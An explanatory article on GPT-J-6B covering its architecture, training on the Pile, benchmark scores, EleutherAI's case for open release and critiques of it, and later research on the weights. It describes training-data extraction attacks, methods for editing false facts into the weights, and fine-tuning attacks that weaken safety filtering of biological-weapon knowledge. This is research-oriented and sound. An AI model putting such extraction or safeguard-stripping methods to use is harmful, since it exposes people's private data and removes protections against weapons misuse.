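# GPT-J-6B: the 2021 open release and what was built on it

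## How GPT-J-6B was built and released

GPT-J-6B is a language model with about six billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released them in June 2021 with EleutherAI, then a volunteer research group, on terms that let anyone download, modify and sell them. On standard tests, GPT-J scored about as well as the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 closest to it in size.

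OpenAI announced GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, in 2020 but did not release the weights. Developers could send text to the model through a paid interface and get text back. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* describes this arrangement as background to GPT-J's release.

EleutherAI began as an attempt to build a copy of GPT-3 that outsiders could use and study. According to EleutherAI, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server; it became a non-profit institute in 2023. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They believed that open access would help safety research, as the group argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model*.

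Their first models were called GPT-Neo. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) describes months of struggle with Mesh TensorFlow, the software library it needed to train large models on Google's TPUs (chips built for machine learning). The group trained two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and stored them for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. Both performed worse than GPT-3 models of the same size. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, the larger GPT-Neo got 62.2% right and its GPT-3 counterpart got 67.1%, according to GPT-J's model card, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*. When GPT-J came out, Leahy conceded to VentureBeat that GPT-Neo had lagged behind GPT-3.

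GPT-J was something of a stopgap. The group's main plan was to train a far larger model, GPT-NeoX, on graphics processors that the cloud company CoreWeave had promised, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware. Some TPUs were idle in the meantime, so Wang wrote a new code library, Mesh Transformer JAX, to train a medium-sized model on them.

According to Komatsuzaki's blog post announcing the model, Komatsuzaki proposed and planned the project and chose the model's settings, while Wang wrote the code and ran the experiments. The model card describes a smaller role for Komatsuzaki, mentioning advice on experiment design and the writing of the posts. EleutherAI provided general help and the training text, and Gao tested the baseline models. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which expects users to share their code and models, supplied the computing power for free. Google made no announcement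 of its own, which Jack Clark (2021) found puzzling in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI. Clark did not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments for release but was glad to be able to read them, and wondered whether Google had a policy on the spread of such models.

### The design

Given a stretch of text, GPT-J assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and GPT-J has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the same as GPT-2 and GPT-3. In pretraining, the first stage of training and the one that takes the most computation, a program runs real text through the model and compares each prediction with the actual next token. If the model gave that token probability p, the error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The program then adjusts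 every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. To generate text with the trained model, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training on a smaller dataset, called fine-tuning, can change what a model writes, but Wang and Komatsuzaki released GPT-J with pretraining only.

Like GPT-3, GPT-J is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes the vectors through 28 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention lets a token's vector draw on the vectors of the tokens before it. GPT-J splits this work among 16 "heads", which handle 256 dimensions each. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It expands the vector to 16,384 numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096. The model can take in up to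 2,048 tokens at a time.

These figures are enough to work out the size of the model. Attention needs four square tables of weights, each 4,096 by 4,096. The feed-forward part needs two tables of 4,096 by 16,384, which hold as many weights as eight of the square ones. So:

- one layer: 12 × 4,096² ≈ 201.3 million weights
- 28 layers: ≈ 5.637 billion
- two tables that convert tokens to vectors and back: 2 × 50,400 × 4,096 ≈ 0.413 billion
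- total: ≈ 6.050 billion

The tables have 50,400 rows, slightly more than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The model card lists 6,053,381,344 parameters. The sum above leaves out small items such as bias terms, which account for at least part of the difference.

Wang and Komatsuzaki never wrote a full paper on GPT-J-6B's design. The best explanation is in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which covers EleutherAI's next model, a near-exact copy of the design. The paper describes two main departures from GPT-3.

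One concerns word order. Attention compares tokens by multiplying a "query" vector from one with a "key" vector from another, and nothing in that multiplication depends on where the tokens stand. GPT-3 deals with this by learning a separate vector for each position and adding it to the token's own. GPT-J uses rotary position embedding instead. It groups the dimensions of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, the product of a query q at position m and a key k at position n becomes

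(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k

and only the distance between the two tokens is left in it. Different pairs turn at different speeds, so that some register small distances and others large ones. GPT-J rotates only 64 of the 256 dimensions in each head. Black and colleagues found in early experiments that a quarter was the best compromise between quality and speed.

The other departure saves time. In GPT-3 the two parts of a layer run one after the other, so the feed-forward part has to wait for the output of attention. GPT-J feeds both the same input and adds up the results:

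y = x + Attn(LN(x)) + FF(LN(x))

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and LN is a step that rescales it. When a layer's weights are split across many chips, each chip computes only part of the result, and the chips must stop to combine their parts. The parallel order is faster because it requires one such stop per layer in each direction, forward and backward, instead of two. In Mesh Transformer JAX, this raised throughput by about 15%, with the error falling at a similar rate, though the comparison covered only the early part of training.

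Komatsuzaki mentions a further choice made for speed: heads twice as wide as those in the comparable GPT-3 model, at little cost in quality.

### The training text

GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 825 gigabytes of mostly English text that EleutherAI had released on New Year's Day 2021. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, assembled it from 22 sources because they thought varied text would give a model broader knowledge than web pages alone. Filtered web pages make up 18% of it by weight, biomedical papers from PubMed Central 14%, and a set of books called Books3 12%. Much of the remainder is scientific preprints, computer code, court opinions, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange, along with unusual sources such as the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. The better sources are repeated, so that a single pass over the Pile includes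 Wikipedia three times.

Books3 was the legally doubtful part. It came from a copy of Bibliotik, which *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes as a private tracker, or members-only file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues admitted that the host did not have the rights holders' permission to post the books, and they counted Books3 among five components whose authors had no chance to consent. They argued that their use was fair under American law because it was non-commercial, served a very different purpose from the original, and required whole books, since a model learns long-range connections only from long texts. A company selling a product built on GPT-J could hardly have claimed non-commercial use. Authors have since sued several companies for training models on Books3, and EleutherAI now maintains the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text.

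### The training run

Training took roughly five weeks on a TPU v3-256 pod, a cluster of Google's chips. The model processed 402 billion tokens in 383,500 steps, or about a million tokens per step. Training covered the weighted Pile about once, since one pass is about 395 billion tokens by the ratio of tokens to bytes that Gao and colleagues report.

GPT-J-6B trained at 151,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 402 billion tokens take 31 days, which fits the stated five weeks if there were some interruptions. GPT-Neo's 2.7-billion-parameter model had trained at 148,000 tokens per second on the same hardware, so the new code trained a model more than twice as large at about the same speed.

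A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. For GPT-J that gives

6 × 6.05 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²² operations

which agrees with the model card. The card lists 1.2 × 10²² for the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ for the largest GPT-3. GPT-J thus cost about a quarter more computation than its nearest rival and a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on the full-sized model.

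### How well it did

EleutherAI tested GPT-J "zero-shot", that is, without showing it any examples of the task first. Besides LAMBADA the tests were Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, where guessing scores 25%) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The model card gives these scores:

| Model | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
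|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 62.2% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-J 6B | 69.7% | 65.3% | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 69.3% | 65.6% | 68.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 70.3% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3 175B | 76.2% | 70.2% | 78.9% | 81.0% |

OpenAI reported the scores for GPT-3 6.7B and 175B, and it set up its tests differently from EleutherAI, so the comparison is imperfect. Curie's scores are more comparable in one respect, because EleutherAI ran the same test software on Curie through OpenAI's interface. But OpenAI had not said how large Curie was. Gao and colleagues assumed in the Pile paper that it had 13 billion parameters; by 2022, Black and colleagues put it at 6.7 billion.

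Either way, GPT-J is level or slightly behind, and well short of the full GPT-3. There is also a warning under the table that some of the test questions may have been in the training text, a problem known as contamination. Nobody had checked the Pile for overlap with the tests, and OpenAI had failed to remove certain overlaps from GPT-3's data, so both models' scores could be somewhat too high.

GPT-J's performance varied across tasks more than its averages suggest. Black and colleagues compared it with an open 6.7-billion-parameter model from FairSeq, a Facebook project, and found GPT-J clearly worse on HellaSwag, which they could not explain. GPT-J was better at arithmetic than both the FairSeq models and GPT-3. They suspected that the mathematics in the Pile was responsible, but cautioned that the better results might not reflect better reasoning, since GPT-J did best on sums whose numbers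 appeared often in the Pile.

In one of the samples in Komatsuzaki's post, GPT-J was asked to prove that any cyclic group is abelian, a first-year algebra exercise. It produced text that looked like a proof but assumed the conclusion halfway through. Komatsuzaki said the model was imitating the style of a proof, but VentureBeat reported that it could prove simple theorems and gave this one as the example. All these results date from 2021 and 2022. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and can prove open conjectures and complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day.

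### Was it the largest open model?

EleutherAI's page for GPT-J describes it as the largest publicly available GPT-3-style language model in the world when it was released. In a statement published on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Stella Biderman made the broader claim that it was the largest publicly available language model in the world at the time, without limiting the comparison to GPT-3-style models.

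By parameter count alone, this is wrong, because Megatron-11B, with 11 billion parameters, was already public. Its documentation, fairseq's *Megatron-11b*, offers a 19-gigabyte download and reports a respectable score for predicting Wikipedia text. But people who downloaded the weights could not reproduce the advertised quality. EleutherAI left the model's test results blank in the GPT-J table for that reason, and Black and colleagues could not get the released code to work. Phang and colleagues mention Megatron-11B in a footnote and set it aside because it did worse than much smaller models.

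The title also has to be limited to English models. *PanGu-α* (2021) described a Chinese model of the same name that April. It has a 13-billion-parameter version, and PCNL's *PanGu-α Introduction* offers the weights for download but doesn't give the date they first appeared. Phang and colleagues are more precise than the web page. They call GPT-J the largest public "decoder-only" (GPT-type) model in English, and reserve the title of largest English model of any type for GPT-NeoX-20B. Their narrower claim about GPT-J seems right, provided that only models that work are counted.

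### What came with the weights, and on what terms

The release included the weights, partially trained versions of the model, the code, a notebook for trying the model out and a free web demonstration. Wang's notes on the code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *mesh-transformer-jax* page, list a 9-gigabyte download for running the model and a 61-gigabyte one that includes the extra data needed to continue training. Komatsuzaki said on Twitter that any hardware with a little over 12 gigabytes of memory could in principle run GPT-J. Fine-tuning required at least a small TPU machine.

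The weights carry the standard open-source Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and resell the work for any purpose. However, EleutherAI states in the model card that GPT-J is not meant for deployment without "fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation", is not a product, and cannot be used for interactions with people as it stands. The model may produce offensive or false text without warning, so a person should review or filter what it writes. A later addition to the card explains that GPT-J will not answer requests as ChatGPT does, because it was not trained to follow instructions.

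None of this binds anyone who downloads the weights. BigScience, a research collaboration that also released large models, instead chose a licence written with the potential harms of language models in mind.

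## Why EleutherAI released it, and the objections

EleutherAI gave its reasons in a short blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which was online by the time Clark wrote about GPT-J in June 2021. The post defends the group's plan to copy GPT-3 at full size and does not mention GPT-J. GPT-J had about 1/29 as many parameters as GPT-3, so it was safer to release than a full-size copy, but probably less useful for research. The group admitted that release was a trade-off but was "by now quite certain" that it would do more good than harm.

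### Safety research needs the weights

EleutherAI thought the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be a transformer like GPT-3, only much larger and with no new scientific ideas. In that case, researchers could learn about the dangerous system in advance by studying smaller models of the same kind. They would need the weights for interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour, because an interface that only returns text hides those workings. They would also need fairly large models, since some abilities show up only at scale. Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, for instance, is hard to notice in small models.

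GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". This left time for safety research before models became that dangerous. By the same reasoning, EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the post gives no rule for models in between. Parameter count is also a crude measure of danger, as Megatron-11B's poor results show. GPT-3's clean record is decent evidence that the model would not run out of control by itself, but weaker evidence about what people would do with unsupervised copies, because OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an interface and could cut off users.

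Some people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend, doubted the benefits. According to Leahy, they asked why GPT-2 was not enough and challenged him to name three experiments that required the larger model. Leahy thought he could, but that the question missed the point because people learn about such models by building them and studying them closely. That claim is hard to judge beforehand. Researchers later used GPT-J's weights in interpretability work, but EleutherAI reports in its second retrospective that it received "zero serious requests" for the partially trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B, which it had promised to anyone who asked.

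The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from advanced AI, declined Leahy's application for EleutherAI. One of its grant-makers later recalled that the project looked mostly like capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. The fund was interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research instead. Others worried that anything that helped safety researchers would equally help people who cared only about building stronger systems.

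EleutherAI replied in 2022 that its models were far behind the frontier and so added very little to progress towards human-level AI, and that there was a significant chance alignment research would need large language models if it was to work on future systems at all. This argument requires a model that is advanced enough for safety researchers to learn from but too far behind to help the leading laboratories. GPT-J plausibly met both conditions, because OpenAI and Google had better models and most academics had none. The argument gets weaker as open models approach the frontier.

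### Could anyone have been stopped?

EleutherAI also argued that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper. The paper showed that the recipe was simply to spend more on a known design. If language models kept improving steadily with more parameters, text and computing power, as the scaling laws predicted, any well-funded organisation could do the same. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators at about six months at best, and EleutherAI listed six other large-model projects, among them Switch Transformer and PanGu-α. The group reasoned that if volunteers could build such a model in their free time on donated computers, "just about anyone can".

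EleutherAI's reliance on donated computers weakens this argument. Clark saw the release as a sign of a "multi-polar AI world", in which many groups follow different strategies for spreading the technology. But the volunteers could hardly have trained GPT-J without a patron like Google, and Clark could only guess at Google's policy on such models. So the owners of large computing clusters could have held back a group like EleutherAI, even if they could not have held back one another.

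Google withheld some of its own models. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, told the researcher Ben Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason, and that managers were genuinely worried about generative models "falling into the wrong hands".

At least one rich company also needed longer than the six months to match GPT-3. Meta took about two years, with OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier knew of no earlier model in GPT-3's class whose developer had given outsiders the weights.

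In a 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Cottier tried to estimate how much time developers save when others publish their work:

| Material | Project affected | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings, which OpenAI published | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks saved | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI published it | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months saved | 1 to 6 months |
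| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI published it | OPT-175B | 2 weeks saved | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Lack of a large enough dataset and the code to prepare one | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Access to OPT-175B and BLOOM, BigScience's open model | Language models' performance on practical tasks | half a month gained | 0 to 2 months |

These estimates are one researcher's best guesses, and none of them concerns GPT-J, but they give some support to EleutherAI's reply about the frontier. Cottier thought open weights had probably not done much to speed up the development of more advanced models, because the developers of those models were held back by a lack of computing power and skilled people. If OPT-175B did little to speed up that work, GPT-J presumably did even less.

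The estimates also point to a tension in EleutherAI's argument. GPT-3's code would have saved the volunteers two months but Meta only two weeks. If capable organisations will build a model anyway, its release makes little difference to them, and most of the effects, good and bad, come from people who could not have built it. Leahy came close to this view months before GPT-J came out, when he told VentureBeat that releasing a model would not meaningfully change the trend towards cheap, convincing text, and that the most EleutherAI could do was give access to "low-resource users, especially academics". Low-resource users may also include spammers and harassers.

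The post deals with them by assuming that harm is heavy-tailed: the most dangerous 1% of actors probably do more than 99% of the damage. If so, everyone else combined does less than 1%, and giving them a model does little harm. EleutherAI offered no data for this figure. The post also argues that nobody can stop *well-funded* actors, then that the most *dangerous* actors do nearly all the harm, which only works if these are the same people. They may well be for state propaganda, but they probably aren't for fraud, harassment or a lone attacker looking for help with a weapon, and a free tool could make someone dangerous who wasn't before. GPT-4chan, the best-known misuse of GPT-J, was one person's project.

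GPT-J was limited enough that being wrong about this was unlikely to be disastrous. Relying on the same argument would be much riskier for a model that could give real help with a biological weapon.

### "Photoshop for text"

Many people feared that language models would flood public discussion with propaganda and fake comments. EleutherAI answered that the weakness lay in how society decides what to believe, and that hiding one tool would not fix it. It argued that people had to study the attacks and develop defences. The group called withholding models "security theatre" because a company could put its model behind a paid interface at almost no cost and take credit for safety, while troll farms and social media algorithms did more harm. It also compared language models to "Photoshop for text" and argued that nobody had dealt with doctored photographs by banning Photoshop.

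The comparison is limited because in 2021 a person still had to make each doctored picture, whereas a program could run a language model all night without anyone reading the output. EleutherAI was also arguing against a rather strong claim, that delay *solves* the problem. A more modest claim is that delay gives people time to prepare defences, and EleutherAI itself valued time highly when it spoke of doing safety research before models became dangerous.

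Leahy's remarks to VentureBeat have a related problem. He argued that an extremist would find it much cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm than to use a model like GPT-3. But in the same interview he said the price of convincing digital content would inevitably fall. If it keeps falling, using a model will eventually be cheaper than hiring a troll farm, so his argument applied at most to the models of the day.

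EleutherAI's complaint about paid interfaces has held up better. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told US senators that the safety filters on commercial models were better at making them look safe than at making them safe. Biderman also said that outsiders could not check because companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the limits of their models. This is a good reason to distrust a company's assurances, but it does not show that open release is safer. A company can repair a faulty filter or withdraw a model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

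### How the authors' positions moved

Leahy left EleutherAI and co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company that launched in March 2022. It keeps its research private by default and does not normally publish its models. Leahy denied that his beliefs had changed. He said EleutherAI had argued for releasing particular models for particular reasons, and had kept at least two discoveries secret for a time. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

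In an interview after the move, Leahy said "It may have been a mistake to release GPT-J", but added that he did not think so. His reasons were that some of his favourite interpretability papers had used GPT-J, and that building models had taught him things he was using at Conjecture. He also said that four of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI had gone into alignment.

His interviewer later tried to score the group's record, counting the harm from publishing the GPT-3 paper as −1. The interviewer's 80% range was −0.4 to +0.2 for releasing GPT-J and +0.2 to +1 for getting machine-learning researchers interested in alignment. The numbers are guesswork, but EleutherAI quite possibly had more influence through the people it drew in than through the weights.

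By 2026 Leahy had stepped down as Conjecture's chief executive and was discussing, on Modern CTO's *Episode 960*, why banning superintelligence outright might be the safest course. This is consistent with the quadrillion-parameter limit. But a ban only makes sense if governments can stop well-funded developers, so it fits less well with his view before GPT-J that whoever had the biggest computer would build the biggest model and that nobody could really do anything about it.

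EleutherAI changed direction for different reasons. According to the second retrospective, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out in February 2022. By the end of the year it was in a three-way tie for sixth, and the largest matched the original GPT-3 in size. The group felt that "the torch had been passed" and that it could now study models, which it said had always been the plan. Volunteers were also leaving for paid work, including Wang and Gao, who both went to OpenAI, and for a while the remaining members wondered whether EleutherAI was finished. In December 2022 it released Pythia, a family of models for studying how models change during training.

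These larger models bore out EleutherAI's prediction that others would open up the technology anyway, but partly because of EleutherAI's own work. Meta trained OPT-175B partly on a portion of EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, and EleutherAI members worked on BLOOM.

EleutherAI later studied how to make an open model safer when anyone can retrain it, a problem the 2021 post had left aside. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a project with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether filtering the training text could keep a model ignorant of dangerous biology. A program searched the text for about 6,000 suspicious terms. In the full version, a small classifier then determined which documents containing at least two of those terms to discard. The full process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team trained models of 6.9 billion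 parameters, close to GPT-J's size, on filtered and unfiltered text.

The filtered models scored near chance on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with little or no loss on general tests. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. Their scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards added after pretraining were far more fragile, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text broke the ones in the experiment.

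Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so an attack on this scale takes far less compute than building a model from scratch. Filtering also did little once the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI says it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data but hopes it will be enough against "data-scarce actors". These are roughly the people the heavy-tail argument had treated as negligible.

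EleutherAI still supports openness and objects to leaving decisions about AI to the employees of a few companies. It runs a programme on safer pretraining for open-weight models with the research organisation FAR.AI. But it now thinks safeguards matter more as open models approach the frontier. By August 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and about six months behind the best closed ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

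Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the filtering study, has become more worried. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) feared that the study had painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution. In 2025, O'Brien had played down attacks that give a model search tools, arguing that an attacker could use the same tools without the model. After a year of watching AI agents automate experiments, O'Brien no longer found that argument convincing and urged developers of open models to invest immediately in safeguards that survive retraining.

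## What researchers and companies did with the weights

EleutherAI had published both GPT-J and its training text, the Pile, which few developers did. OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, but not the training text. With both, researchers could check whether a sentence GPT-J produced was new or copied from the Pile.

### Memorized text

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem if a passage contains someone's phone number. In an early attack on GPT-2, researchers found only about 600 such passages because they had to confirm each one by hand.

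In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked model output against the Pile. They call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given a k-token passage that comes directly before the string in the training data, reproduces the string exactly by picking the likeliest token at every step. For instance, if the Pile contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

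The team set s at 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Testing the whole Pile would have taken a graphics processor more than 30 years, so they tested samples. One was a random sample of 100,000 sequences. But most text in the Pile occurs only a few times, so a random sample contains almost nothing that occurs hundreds of times. For the main experiments, they sorted sequences by how often they occur, from twice to about 900 times, and took 1,000 from each frequency band. They repeated this for ten lengths between 50 and 500 tokens, which produced about 500,000 sequences.

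On this weighted sample, GPT-J reproduced 33% of the sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. These figures overstate how much of the Pile the model memorized, because the sample is full of repeated text. On the random sample, GPT-J correctly produced the last 50 tokens of 7% of the 1,000-token sequences.

A capable model can correctly continue some text it hasn't memorized, such as a list of consecutive numbers. To estimate how often this happened, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. On the weighted sample, GPT-2 completed about 6% correctly, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did hardly better than small ones, but among EleutherAI's models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct completions by 19 percentage points.

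On the random sample, GPT-J scored 7% and the largest GPT-2 scored 2%. From these results, the team estimated that at least 1% of the Pile, roughly eight gigabytes, is extractable from GPT-J but not from GPT-2. The true figure is higher if GPT-2's training data included some of the same web pages.

Carlini's measure is close to a worst case for privacy, because it assumes the person asking already has the words that come before the secret. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They prompted models, including GPT-J (which they call "GPT-Neo 6B"), with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and searched the training data for any stretch of 50 or more tokens that matched the output. They use "extractable" only for text an attacker can get without the training data, and they call what Carlini's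 measure captures "discoverable" memorization.

One billion tokens of GPT-J's output contained 591,475 different 50-token sequences from the Pile, and 500 billion tokens contained more than 30 million. These sequences can overlap, so one long memorized passage may count many times. The larger attack also required generating more text than GPT-J processed in training.

Neither team had to inspect the weights, because they needed only the model's output, which an interface can supply. Nasr and colleagues also extracted more than ten thousand memorized examples from ChatGPT for about $200. But OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training text, so they had to assemble nine terabytes of web data as a substitute and could recognize only memorized text that appeared in it. Carlini and colleagues had similar trouble with Meta's OPT models, which reproduced far less of the Pile than EleutherAI's did.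 They could not tell whether this was because Meta had removed duplicates or because its dataset was different. The open dataset mattered more than the open weights for this kind of research, although the weights made it affordable to generate half a trillion tokens and meant that no company could suspend the researchers' accounts.

### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) also used the Pile to test whether GPT-J could really do arithmetic. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then had GPT-J multiply and add, using common numbers below 100 as the first term and numbers from 1 to 50 as the second. For each task they computed a performance gap, the model's accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus its accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

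With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. It did well with the most common numbers and failed at nearly everything involving the rarest ones, a gap of 77.6 percentage points. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. GPT-J did much better at addition, getting 88.2% right with a gap of 16.8 points.

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the errors. Common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than by 97. But difficulty is a less convincing explanation for differences between neighbouring numbers such as 23 and 24. GPT-J's accuracy on those two differed by more than 20 points.

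The team also replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so the model had to infer its meaning from solved examples. With 16 examples, accuracy on addition fell from 88.6% to 26.2%. But GPT-J converted decades to years almost perfectly after eight examples, with no gap. That task only requires putting a zero on the end of the number, so the model could evidently apply a simple enough rule.

As with memorization, the researchers needed only an interface to ask the model their questions. But they could not have run the same analysis on GPT-3, because they had no way to count how often numbers appeared in its training data.

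### Rewriting a fact

Model editing does require the weights. The aim is to change a few of them directly, so that the model states a different fact, without retraining it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It begins by finding out which parts of the model matter for recalling a fact, a procedure they call causal tracing. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

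1. Run the model normally and save all the vectors it computes along the way.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the saved vectors, at one token and one layer, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

In the largest GPT-2, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect ran through the feed-forward parts of the layers. A follow-up study, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), repeated the tracing on GPT-J with 501 facts and found a similar pattern, with the important feed-forward parts in layers 3 to 8.

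ROME treats the second weight table in a feed-forward part, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that goes into the table and identifies the subject, and the value v = Wk is what comes out, such as the properties of the Space Needle. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value. It gets the key k\* by running the subject's name through the model after various random snippets of text and averaging the results. It finds the value v\* by gradient descent, adjusting a vector until the model answers "Paris". Then it changes the table:

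Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that the table normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse limits the effect of the change on those keys, so that other facts are altered as little as possible. "Rank-one" means that the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. In GPT-J, the column and row together contain 20,480 numbers, which specify a change to a table of 67 million weights.

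Meng and colleagues used ROME, a model-editing method, to insert 2,000 false statements into GPT-J, one at a time. After the edit, the model rated the false answer likelier than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before the edit. Simple fine-tuning inserted the false statements just as well, but the model then preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 10.3% of the time, because it gave the new answer for them too.

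### Ten thousand facts at once

ROME began to fail on GPT-J at around 32 edits. The follow-up study's method, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts together. It puts all the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the values they should produce in M₁, and looks for the change Δ to the old table W₀ that gives the smallest total squared error over old and new facts:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − W₀K₁

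R is the old table's error on the new facts. C₀ represents the facts already stored there. Nobody knows exactly what those are, so MEMIT estimates C₀ from a sample of ordinary text and multiplies it by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant preserves the old facts better but makes the new ones less accurate.

MEMIT also spreads its changes over layers 3 to 8. It calculates the total change needed at layer 8, alters layer 3 to supply a sixth of it, measures what is still missing, alters layer 4 to supply a fifth of that, and so on.

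The table gives results on GPT-J after 10,000 false statements were edited into its weights. MEND is a rival method in which a second network learns to predict the weight changes. Fluency measures the variety of word combinations in the model's text and drops when the text is repetitive.

| Method | Prefers new answer | Same, prompt reworded | Similar subjects still right | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
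| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 294 |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 618 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |

MEND left the model practically unchanged, and after ROME the model was roughly as likely to give the old answer as the new one. MEMIT worked, but made the model somewhat less accurate on neighbouring facts. MEMIT's edits took about seven and a half hours, and GPT-J fitted on one 48-gigabyte graphics card, whereas GPT-NeoX-20B needed two.

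Editing the model to say that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple does not teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook, which takes a separate edit. Damage also builds up over successive edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J repeatedly, using 2,000 facts, and found that the model's recall of other stored facts steadily got worse.

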